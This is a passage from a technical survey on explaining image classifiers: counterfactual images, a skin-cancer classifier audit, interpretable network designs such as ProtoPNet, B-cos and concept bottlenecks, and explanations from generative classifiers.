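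The experiment shows that invisible patterns are enough for considerable accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute to the label of any particular photograph. An engineer can still establish that the lake matters, but can't conclude from this that invisible patterns don't. In medicine, explanations based on visible features may miss much of what a classifier uses. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes networks that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina and race from X-rays and similar images. Researchers have explained the first ability only in part and found no clear basis for the second. DeGrave leaves open whether people could learn to see the relevant patterns or whether the patterns are more like adversarial perturbations.

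### Searching among realistic images

Most methods for making counterfactual images avoid invisible changes by considering only images that could be real photographs. They use a generator G, a network that turns a short code z into an image, and search among codes instead of pixels:

minimize distance(z, z₀), provided that the classifier gives G(z) the label y′

Here z₀ is the code that reproduces the original photograph. A good generator has learned to draw birds and lakes but not faint static, so a small step in its latent space usually changes the image in a visible and plausible way. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) argue that an explanation must be realistic to be useful. For example, it doesn't help a loan applicant to learn that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan, since that is impossible.

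In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues search for the nearest code at which the classifier finds two chosen classes equally likely and all others less likely. In one test, they gave a classifier a known shortcut by training it on handwritten digits with a small grey square added to the top left corner of every 8. The classifier then recognized only 5% of normal 8s, and labelled 77% of other digits as 8 when they had the square. When the method was used to find what would turn another digit into an 8, it correctly drew a square in the corner.

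They then trained a VGG-16 network to sort photographs of faces into blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men, with 95% accuracy. To explain why the network had called a woman dark-haired rather than blonde, the method changed mainly her eyes. A similar method without the condition on the other classes changed most of the face, because it drifted towards "dark-haired man".

Feghahati and colleagues checked the result by lightening the eyes by hand, and report that this changed the label to "blonde". They conclude that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. In their plots, lightening the eyes moved the probabilities of the two classes in the predicted directions, but one stayed between about 0.91 and 0.94 and the other between 0.04 and 0.08, which is too little movement to change the label. The plots do show that eye colour influenced the network, but showing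 that it mattered more than hair colour would require a comparable edit to the hair, which they do not report.

A generator can only reveal features that it can draw. StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style*, therefore uses the classifier to train the generator. An encoder turns each photograph into a code, and the generator redraws the photograph from this code and the classifier's output. Training penalizes the generator if the result looks artificial, differs from the original, or gets a different output from the classifier. The last penalty forces the generator to preserve details that affect the classifier's output, even tiny ones.

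The generator converts the code into a long list of "style coordinates", each of which tends to control one aspect of the picture. StylEx raises and lowers every coordinate on many images and measures the average change in the classifier's score. It selects the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images for which this one change was enough, and repeats the search on the rest. People then name what changed in the edited images, for example "glasses".

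The table shows how many of 1,000 images got a different label after changes to at most ten coordinates.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
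| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

A generator trained without the classifier worked almost as well for faces as one trained with it, but it was useless for retinas because it produced only healthy ones. Anyone relying on it might have concluded that no visible change could alter the label. Even when the generator was trained with the classifier, changing the label of 94% of the cat and dog images took 40 coordinates, because cats and dogs differ in so many ways.

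StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, avoid this with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise and can follow written instructions. Their method, DiffEx, begins by showing a few images to a model that handles both pictures and text, and asking it for a hierarchical list of properties. For birds, the list goes from "beak" to "beak shape" to "hooked". The diffusion model then edits each photograph to add or change a property, and DiffEx measures the effect:

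influence of a property = |average score after the edit − average score before|

Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx keeps only the most influential broad categories, tests their subtypes, and keeps a subtype only if it has more influence than its parent category. DiffEx showed that adding a collar made a classifier more likely to label an animal "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training data.

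DiffEx is convenient, but unlike the original optimization, it measures the effects of properties on a list and does not look for the smallest change. It can miss a property that isn't on the list or whose broad category had little influence. Because it averages before taking the absolute value, a property that raises the score of half the images and lowers that of the other half by the same amount gets an influence of 0. Some entries are also too vague to explain much. The first entry for retinal scans is "glaucoma", a diagnosis, so the edit may change anything the diffusion model associates with the word.

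### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

The most thorough use of counterfactual images so far is probably *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, an audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues of five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two (DeepDerm and ModelDerm) came from academic research, and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of a competition winner. An attribution map would help little here because colour, texture and pigment patterns overlap in the same region, as Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, points out in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024).

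The team used 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They trained one generator per classifier on each collection, ten in all. Each generator learned to turn an image into a similar, realistic one that would receive a chosen output from the classifier. The team used the generators to make a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same lesion. Comparing these two versions, instead of comparing either with the original, cancels out any change that the generator makes to every image.

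In earlier versions of the technique, a second network checked whether each generated "malignant" image looked like real images that the classifier had classified as malignant. This rewarded the generator for adding anything common in such images, whether or not it affected the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues removed that reward by having the second network compare the generated images with all real images instead.

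Two dermatologists then compared the versions without knowing which was which or which classifier was involved. They first described the differences in their own words, and later chose from a list based on those descriptions. The final set had 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical photographs, which gave 1,920 comparisons across five classifiers and two dermatologists. The team kept an image only if its counterfactuals worked and looked realistic for all five classifiers, so the results may not hold for images that were harder to alter.

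The most common difference for every classifier was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. The classifiers generally treated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as doctors do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which were not in its training data. Some other differences had no obvious medical relevance. Hair on the surrounding skin usually made the classifiers more likely to label dermatoscope images benign. The pinkness of the surrounding skin differed in up to 42% of pairs, and some classifiers treated it as a sign of a benign lesion and others as a sign of a malignant one.

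The pinkness usually covered the whole picture, so the team suspected that it reflected lighting or the camera's colour balance. They tested this by using a formula, rather than a generator, to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or phone could therefore change a diagnosis in borderline cases.

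This is much stronger evidence than the counterfactuals alone, but only colour was simple enough to test this way. No existing tool could reliably add an irregular pigment pattern, for example, without changing anything else.

### From an altered image to a cause

If the same classifier gives two images different labels, the difference between the images caused the difference in labels. This holds whether a generator made the change or a person did, as with the pasted tag that led a classifier to label a sports car "horse". It is difficult to tell which part of the change was responsible.

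Generators learn from photographs in which many properties occur together, so they tend to change those properties together. In the dermatology audit, "malignant" versions of clinical photographs often had darker skin around the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the generators had changed the skin tone or the lighting. Either would be worrying, but each would need a different fix. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues build their method on codes whose parts are statistically independent, and acknowledge that the method's causal interpretation depends on such modelling choices. A generator trained on Waterbirds might likewise replace the lake whenever it replaced the bird.

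A generator could also mislead without any visible error. If its training rewards it for changing the classifier's output, it may learn to add a faint adversarial pattern along with a visible change such as extra hair. A dermatologist would notice the hair and attribute the new label to it. The colour test rules this out for pinkness, because shifting every pixel in the same way cannot add such a pattern.

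One might instead check whether other classifiers respond to the same images. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports such a test on images of colorectal tumours, in which three independent classifiers all responded in the intended direction. This makes it unlikely that the changes were a quirk of one network. But the check is better evidence that a change resembles real disease than that it explains a particular classifier, because a counterfactual that correctly exposed a shortcut used by only one classifier would fail.

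Even a clean edit shows only one of several changes that could alter the label. The toy classifier from the first section labels a sparrow in a forest "landbird". Adding a lake would change the label to "waterbird", and so would replacing the sparrow with a gull. An engineer who saw only the gull edit would think that the classifier recognized birds and might never discover its reliance on lakes. Feghahati and colleagues note that a counterfactual that looks wrong reveals a problem, but that the classifier may still have problems when the counterfactual looks right. Generating many counterfactuals, as in the dermatology audit, makes a shortcut less likely to go unnoticed.

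Counterfactuals also don't show the steps inside the network. The two networks that could implement the toy classifier have different internal units but would give the same counterfactuals for every picture.

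## Feedforward networks built to be explained

Most attribution maps and counterfactual images are post-hoc explanations. The alternative is to design a network whose own computation serves as the explanation. Generative classifiers are one attempt at this, but many others are feedforward networks with a restricted structure.

### The case against explaining opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build interpretable models for decisions in areas such as medicine and criminal justice, instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. She says "interpretable" has no all-purpose definition, but usually means the designers have constrained the model's form to be useful to someone or to respect what is known about the field. One of her examples is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past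 offences. On data from one Florida county, it predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses over 130 factors.

She argues in part that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user cannot tell when it is wrong. This objection is strong against methods such as LIME, which fit a second, simpler model, but weaker against experiments on the original model, such as removing the source tag from a horse photograph. Those experiments reveal something true about the classifier, even if they cover only a small part of what it does.

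Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much. She shows two attention maps for a photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look almost the same. The maps show which part of the image the network focuses on but not what it does with that part. Some methods have this fault less than others, and a map that only shows a location can still help someone find a shortcut the network relies on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that explanations give opaque models authority and discourage people from looking for models they could understand.

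Her most important premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She bases this on the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one for a given dataset. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes an interpretable model.

For image classifiers, the most serious objection to this premise comes from Rudin's own later work. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains that Rashomon sets are large when the data are noisy, meaning that the same input can have different outcomes. For example, police may arrest only one of two people with identical records again, whereas identical photographs always contain the same objects. She accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise and lists computer vision among them. In 2018, she also made a more modest claim about vision, that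 designers can build "some forms of interpretability" into a network without losing accuracy.

How much people gain from an interpretable model is also uncertain. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

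### Adding up small patches

BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced, is a ResNet-50 modified so that it never combines information from distant parts of the image. It turns each small patch (9, 17 or 33 pixels wide) into 2,048 numbers and computes a score for each class from these alone. The score for the image is the average:

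score of a class = (1/number of patches) × sum over patches of (class weights · numbers for the patch)

The patch scores form an attribution map that needs no baseline. Altering two regions that are far enough apart changes the score by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. BagNet therefore could not compute the earlier example f = a + b − ab, in which bird and water are redundant, unless a single patch contained both. It also ignores how the parts are arranged, so, as Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

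The patches with the highest scores show that BagNet often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background. Many of the photographs show someone holding up the fish. The patch scores are exact, but "fingers" is a person's description of what the patches have in common. A deep network still computes each patch's score, and the map of these scores does not show how.

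*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces a similar transformer, the Hindered Transformer (HiT). It processes the patches separately, and only the class token collects information from them, so the class score is a sum of contributions from every patch at every layer. On an insertion test with ImageNet photographs, HiT's own maps scored 0.57, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM maps of the same network (higher is better).

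Unlike BagNet's patch scores, HiT's contributions depend on each other. The attention weights for all patches add up to 1, so removing one patch increases the weights of the rest. Therefore, although the contributions add up to the original photograph's score, they do not predict exactly how that score would change if a patch were missing. Jeanneret and colleagues also acknowledge that their maps show where the evidence was but not which features the network used, a limitation Rudin objected to in post-hoc maps.

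### Comparing patches with examples

Rudin's own example for computer vision is ProtoPNet, which she developed with Chen, Li and colleagues in *This Looks Like That* (2018). ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are patches from training images. It has ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset.

A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers (a code) in each cell. Each prototype is also a code. ProtoPNet finds the cell whose code is closest to the prototype, at distance d, and computes

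similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. The class score is a weighted sum:

score of a class = sum over prototypes of weight × similarity

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes so that images have patches close to prototypes of their own class and far from those of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded patch from a training image of its class, so that people can view the prototype as part of an image. The third adjusts the weights between prototypes and classes, pushing those that link a class to other classes' prototypes towards 0.

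In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototype of that species' head, and the wing had a similarity of 4.4 to a wing prototype. If both weights are 1, the two similarities add 10.9 points to the score for "red-bellied woodpecker".

### One linear map for each image

B-cos networks, introduced by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change what each unit computes. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, which equals

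length of weights × length of input × cos(angle between them)

A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

output = length of input × |cos(angle)|ᴮ × sign of the cosine

With B = 2, a cosine of 0.5 between a unit's input and its weights counts as only 0.25, so the unit responds strongly only if the two closely match. Training the network to give high scores to the correct class therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns in images of that class.

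The same output can be written as an ordinary weighted sum in which each weight is multiplied by |cos(angle)|ᴮ⁻¹. For any given photograph these multipliers are fixed numbers, so each layer acts as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives a single one, W(x), for the whole network:

class scores = W(x) × x

Each input contributes its value times its entry in W(x), and the contributions add up exactly to the score. Black pixels can contribute too, because the network receives 1 − red, 1 − green and 1 − blue as well as the three colours. This avoids the problem that a black baseline causes for black crows.

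Böhle and colleagues note that an ordinary ReLU network, like a B-cos network, acts as a linear map on each image, but the ReLU map usually makes little sense to people even though it is exact. The B-cos map is supposed to be easier to read because its weights look like the patterns they respond to.

The contributions also do not show how the output would change if an input changed, because W(x) would change too. Suppose a unit with B = 2 has inputs 0.6 and 0.8 and weights 1 and 0. The input vector has length 1 and its cosine with the weight vector is 0.6, so the output is 0.6² = 0.36. The first input contributes 0.36 and the second contributes 0. Yet setting the second input to 0 raises the output to 0.6, because the input vector then has length 0.6 and points in the same direction as the weight vector.

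### Five units per class

In an ordinary ResNet-50, all 2,048 units before the final layer contribute to every class score. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) reduce this to 50 units, averaging five per class. They first train the network with an extra loss term that is lower when units respond to different parts of the image. They then select 50 units, fit a final layer in which most weights are 0, and train the rest of the network to suit it.

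Each class score is a constant plus about five products of a weight and an activation, few enough for a person to read. There are over two million ways to choose five units from 50, so the network can still tell hundreds of classes apart. The network requires no labels for parts or properties.

The features here are internal units, and someone still has to work out what they respond to. Norrenbrock and colleagues matched several to properties that people had labelled in the bird photographs. The other features have no names, so an explanation that uses them is a short list of numbers.

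### Named properties as a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by starting from the names. One part of the network estimates whether the image has each property on a list, such as "black wings". These properties are called concepts. A second part, often just a weighted sum, predicts the label from the concept scores:

image → concept scores → label

People have to label the concepts in the training images, although some newer versions get the concepts from other AI models. The bird dataset CUB has 112 concepts for its 200 species. If the model misses a bird's black wings, users can correct that concept and see whether the predicted species changes.

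A "soft" model passes on probabilities or other continuous numbers, while a "hard" model passes on only yes or no for each concept.

### The cost in accuracy

This table compares these designs with ordinary networks. ImageNet accuracy is the share of images whose correct label was the network's top prediction or, for BagNet, among its top five.

| Design | Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
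| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet (top five) | 87.6% | about 93% (ResNet-50) |
| HiT-B | ImageNet | 75.0% | 81.1% (DeiT-B) |
| B-cos transformer | ImageNet | 74.4% | 81.1% (DeiT-B) |
| Sparse final layer, 50 units | ImageNet | 72.8% | 76.1% (ResNet-50) |
| Sparse final layer, 50 units | CUB | 84.0% | 86.6% (ResNet-50) |
| ProtoPNet | CUB, cropped | 79.2% | 82.3% (ResNet-34) |
| ProtoPFormer | CUB | 84.9% | 83.0% (DeiT-S) |
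| Concept bottleneck, soft | CUB | 70–74% | 73% (ResNet-50) |
| Concept bottleneck, hard | CUB | 72–73% | 73% (ResNet-50) |

The CUB figures come from different training setups, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The transformer results are from Jeanneret and colleagues, whose comparison also includes DeiT3-B, an ordinary transformer with better training that reached 83.6% on ImageNet. The concept bottleneck results are from *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026).

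On ImageNet, every design in the table is about 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Böhle and colleagues report that their convolutional B-cos networks perform similarly to the originals, so the loss may depend on the type of network. Norrenbrock and colleagues reached 76.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the ordinary ResNet-50, by still using five units per class but choosing them from 2,048 instead of 50.

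Some designs classify birds at least as accurately as ordinary networks. ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network when both used VGG-19 (78.0% against 75.1%), and its largest loss with any of six networks was 3.5 points. ProtoPFormer, which adds prototypes to a transformer, was also more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. But Jeanneret and colleagues point out that its tokens mix information from different parts of the image, so a match between a token and a prototype may not correspond to one part of the bird.

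These results support Rudin's modest claim that some interpretability is possible with little loss of accuracy. They provide less evidence about networks that people could understand from beginning to end, because most of these designs keep a deep network and simplify only the final steps. *INAM* (Hüls, Perschewski and Stober, 2025) goes further by using a single convolutional layer with filters that people can look at directly. Its model reached 99.2% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only 60.2% on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, where an ordinary ResNet-110 reached 93.6%.

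### Similar codes, different pictures

The sum in ProtoPNet is exact by construction, but "this head looks like that head" may not truly describe a term in it. The network compares codes, and Brendel and Bethge objected early on that two images can have similar codes without sharing anything people would recognize.

*This looks like what?* (2025) discusses an example from ProtoTree, which arranges its comparisons with prototypes in a decision tree. ProtoTree gave a bird photograph similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 with prototypes that may look quite different to a person. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), other researchers found that ProtoPNets struggle with adversarial examples and compression artifacts. A network can therefore judge two patches to be similar or different because of details that people barely notice, much like the invisible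 patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

The location of a match is also uncertain. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. But each cell's code combines information from an area much larger than the cell, so a prototype whose box shows a gull's head may also encode the water around it. BagNet does not have this problem, because each patch's score depends only on that patch.

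ProtoPNet usually shows people only part of the sum, the prototypes with the highest similarities. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) shows that these may not be enough to justify the label. Suppose the best match adds 8 points to "royal penguin" and two weaker matches add 5 points each to "emperor penguin". The label will be "emperor penguin", but someone who sees only the best match would expect "royal penguin". The complete list would prevent this mistake, but it has 2,000 entries for the bird dataset.

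### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a score called "webbed feet" may similarly contain information about something else. Suppose a model has to distinguish gulls from ducks, which both have webbed feet. If it gives every gull a score of 0.91 and every duck a score of 0.99, both scores correctly indicate webbed feet, but the next part of the network can use the difference between them to tell gulls from ducks. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the score for "young".

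Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the label using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information(concept score; label) > information(true concept; label)

Both birds in the example have webbed feet, so the true concept provides no information about the species, but the species can be determined from the score alone. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

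The clearest evidence comes from Alshami and colleagues' tests on PartImageNet, a dataset with 158 classes and only 40 concepts, all coarse parts that many classes share. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts was right only about 12% of the time. Hard models reached 9–10%, but soft models reached 71–75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary ResNet-50. All the hard and soft models predicted the concepts with at least 98% accuracy, so the soft models must have gotten most of their classification accuracy from information that the true concepts do not contain. A user who read the list of parts would not learn what distinguished one class from another.

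Leakage is harder to measure directly. Alshami and colleagues subtract the information in each true concept from the information in its score, then average the results across concepts. This can miss information that only several scores together contain. Measured leakage can also be low because a model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), this gave a design called ECBM a leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model.

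A concept score can respond to the wrong part of the image even after leakage is removed. Alshami and colleagues took models trained on CUB and tested them on synthetic pictures of birds in which one property had been replaced with another. The models detected the new property in only 28–34% of cases, which is worse than chance, and the absence of the old one in 50–61%. Hard models did no better overall than soft ones. The models may have memorized which properties go with each species and predicted those instead of the ones in the picture. The synthetic pictures may also have been unlike the training images.

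Alshami and colleagues also used attribution maps to check whether the evidence for each concept lay inside the labelled part of the bird. The share of total importance inside that part ranged from 26–40% with Grad-CAM to 53–68% with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. The edited pictures are better evidence because they test the concept scores directly.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model that has to recognize reptiles but has no concept for "scales" must get that information some other way or make mistakes. He proposes training models to predict the label well even after users have corrected every concept, so that they remain accurate and respond properly to corrections. He adds that a model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain its predictions, even if it has no leakage.

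This is a good defence of soft models for users who mainly want accurate labels and the ability to correct mistakes, but it is less convincing for users who want to know why an image got its label. In a hard model that uses only its concepts, the yes-or-no answers determine the label, so they fully explain the final step even when the label is wrong. In a leaky model, two images with the same yes-or-no answers can get different labels, and the concept names do not explain the difference.

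## How generative classifiers explain their decisions

Several research groups have tried to read explanations directly from a generative classifier's likelihoods instead of simplifying a feedforward classifier. These likelihoods measure how well a picture fits each class. The approach is easiest to see with handwritten digits.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, trained a separate image generator for each of the ten digits. To classify a picture, they searched each generator's codes for the image closest to it:

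distance to class k = smallest ‖picture − Gₖ(z)‖ over all codes z

The label is the digit with the smallest distance. The explanation consists of the ten images and their distances, and nothing else affects the final comparison. The method labelled 97.81% of test pictures correctly with one type of generator and 98.35% with another, compared with 96.91% for finding the most similar training picture.

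The images also help explain mistakes. The classifier mislabeled one handwritten 6 because the "6" generators could not reproduce it well, so they had probably not learned that way of writing a 6. It mislabeled a handwritten 5 because an "8" generator could produce a very similar image, which is a fault in that generator.

But the ten images do not show how the generators produced them, and the search may miss the closest image. At the time, Wang and colleagues knew of no generator that could reliably reproduce photographs as varied as those in ImageNet.

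### One cluster per class

Mackowiak and colleagues built the first generative classifier that worked at the scale of ImageNet. Their network is invertible, so it can turn a photograph into a code without losing information and turn the code back into the photograph. The code has 150,528 numbers, as many as the photograph.

The network consists of blocks that are easy to undo. Each block splits its input into two halves, u₁ and u₂. It leaves u₁ unchanged and uses a small ordinary network to calculate a scale s and a shift t from it. It then replaces u₂ with

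v₂ = s × u₂ + t

If u₂ = 3, s = 0.5 and t = 1, then v₂ = 2.5. To undo this, the block recalculates s and t from u₁, which is still available, and recovers u₂ = (2.5 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 3. Between blocks, a fixed rotation mixes the numbers so that no part of the input stays unchanged throughout.

In latent space, the codes of each class are supposed to form a round cluster. Mathematically, the cluster is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own centre and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The likelihood of a picture then depends on how far its code is from the centre:

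log p(image | class) = −½ × (distance to the class centre)² + terms that are the same for every class

One of the shared terms, the Jacobian term, accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the picture. The shared terms cancel when the classifier compares classes. If all classes are equally common, the label is therefore the class with the nearest centre, and

p(class | image) = exp(−½ × distance²) ÷ sum of exp(−½ × distance²) over all classes

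Invertible networks classify badly if they learn only to maximize likelihood, so Mackowiak and colleagues combined two losses:

loss = image loss + β × class loss

The image loss is low if the codes of the training pictures fit the clusters, whichever cluster each one falls in. The class loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The weight β trades one against the other:

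| β | Bits per pixel value (lower is better) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (image loss only) | 2.59 | – |
| 1 | 4.34 | 67.30% |
| 2 | 6.14 | 71.73% |
| 4 | 8.72 | 73.69% |
| 8 | 12.35 | 74.59% |
| 32 | 22.68 | 76.18% |
| ∞ (class loss only) | 47.01 | 76.27% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 77.40% |

The middle column measures how well the network models photographs, as the number of bits per pixel value needed to store a photograph using the network's probabilities. An uncompressed image file uses 8 bits per value, and so would a model that treats every possible picture as equally likely. From β = 4 upwards, the network needs more than 8 bits, so it is a worse model of photographs than that one. At β = ∞, the loss is essentially that of an ordinary feedforward network. The versions closest to ResNet-50 in accuracy have therefore lost most of what makes them generative.

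### Both classes fit, or neither does

Suppose codes have only two coordinates, with class A centred at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0). The last column of this table gives the likelihood under A as a fraction of its value at A's centre, without the Jacobian term.

| Code | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Probability of A | Relative likelihood under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 99.97% | 1 |
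| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.14 |
| (0, 10) | 100 | 116 | 99.97% | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| (2, 10) | 104 | 104 | 50% | 3 × 10⁻²³ |

The codes (2, 0) and (2, 10) both give class probabilities of 50:50, but a picture at (2, 0) fits both classes reasonably well, while a picture at (2, 10) fits neither. Class probabilities alone cannot distinguish these cases. One class can even get a high probability when the picture fits neither, as with the code (0, 10).

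The algebra shows why. The lead of A over B is half the difference between the squared distances, which simplifies to

lead = 8 − 4 × (first coordinate)

The second coordinate cancels out, leaving a weighted sum like those in the final layer of a feedforward classifier. The class probabilities therefore contain no more information than a feedforward classifier's would, and the additional information is in the likelihoods.

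In real latent spaces, distances alone are not enough to compare the likelihoods of two photographs, because the Jacobian term differs from picture to picture. In 150,528 dimensions, almost all codes in a cluster also lie far from its centre, at a squared distance of about 150,528. A code very close to the centre would be as unusual as one much further away. Mackowiak and colleagues therefore flagged pictures whose likelihood was unusually low or unusually high compared with training pictures.

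They tried this on photographs with 15 kinds of damage. For β = 2, the area under the ROC curve averaged 73.6, where guessing gives 50. It was 98.5 for one kind of noise but only 30.9 for artificial snow, so the test usually rated snowy pictures as more normal than undamaged ones. For β = ∞, the most accurate version, the average was 44.2, which is no better than guessing. The likelihoods can therefore reveal that no class fits, but not reliably.

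The positions of the centres also explain some of the model's overall behaviour. Similar classes have centres close together, so the network is bound to be uncertain between them. Mackowiak and colleagues calculated an expected uncertainty of 20% between "tabby cat" and "tiger cat". If codes follow the clusters exactly, an uncertainty of 20% corresponds to centres about 1.7 apart, while centres 4 apart, as in the example, give 2.3%. The overlap may be one reason the network was less overconfident than ResNet-50. When the version with β = 1 gave a class a probability of at least 99.7%, it was wrong 3.9 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 6.8 times for ResNet-50.

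### Dividing the distance among regions

To make a heatmap, Mackowiak and colleagues divide the squared distance to a class centre among the parts of the photograph. Just before the final step, the network's output is a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 3,072 numbers in each. The final step, a discrete cosine transform, acts like a rotation and leaves all distances unchanged. They apply the reverse step to the difference between the code and the class centre, which gives a list of numbers w for each cell. Then

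(distance to the class centre)² = sum of ‖w‖² over the 49 cells

Each cell therefore contributes −½‖w‖² to the log-likelihood. Turning the likelihood into a class probability requires one more term, S, the logarithm of the sum of the likelihoods under all classes. S is a single number for the whole picture, so someone has to decide how to share it among the cells:

heat of a cell = −½‖w‖² − the cell's share of S

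The heat of all the cells adds up to the logarithm of the class probability for any way of sharing S, but the map itself can change completely. Suppose that there are just two cells, one with the bird and one with the water, and that each supplies one coordinate of the code. The code is (1, 10), with the same class centres as before. Class A then has a probability of 98.2%, and its heatmap could be either of these:

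| How to share S | Bird | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each cell | 24.74 | −24.76 | −0.02 |
| All to the water | −0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |

When Mackowiak and colleagues divided S evenly, the differences between classes were hard to see, so they chose shares that gave better contrast. This is reasonable for a display, but the value of a single cell then has no fixed meaning, even though the total is exact. Subtracting B's map from A's solves this because S is the same in both. The difference is 4 for the bird and 0 for the water no matter how S is divided, and these add up to A's lead of 4.

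It is also uncertain which part of the photograph a cell describes. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but it can depend on an area up to 538 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel photograph. In practice, nearby pixels usually matter most. For β up to 4, a cell's sensitivity stays above half its peak only within a band about 64 pixels wide. For larger β, the band widens until it resembles that of ResNet-50, so the more accurate versions have less precise maps.

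Mackowiak and colleagues contrast their heatmap with post-hoc methods such as class activation mapping, but both can divide a class score exactly among positions. Class activation mapping can do this in an ordinary ResNet-50 because the score is an average over positions, plus a constant. Both kinds of map start from the last grid and don't explain how the deep network produced it. In the invertible network, the layers before that grid contain 55 million weights, more than twice as many as in ResNet-50. In one photograph of a bird, the heatmap attributed the label "limpkin" to the head, while the feathers fitted an eagle or vulture better. It did not show what about the head resembled a limpkin.

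### Predicting a picture token by token

An autoregressive classifier calculates a likelihood by predicting the picture one part at a time. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025), the model represents a photograph as 680 tokens, which here are entries from a fixed list of visual patterns. The tokens form ten grids, from a single token for the whole picture to a grid of 16 by 16. The network predicts each grid from the coarser ones and the class:

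log p(image | class) = sum over all tokens of log p(token | coarser grids, class)

The label is the class with the highest total. Chen and colleagues explain it with a score they call token-wise mutual information, which measures how much knowing the class helps to predict a token:

score = log [p(token | coarser grids, class) ÷ p(token | coarser grids)]

If a token has a probability of 8% given "little blue heron" and 2% when the network gets no class, its score is log 4, or about 1.4. A negative score means the token is evidence against the class. Scoring every token takes only two runs of the network.

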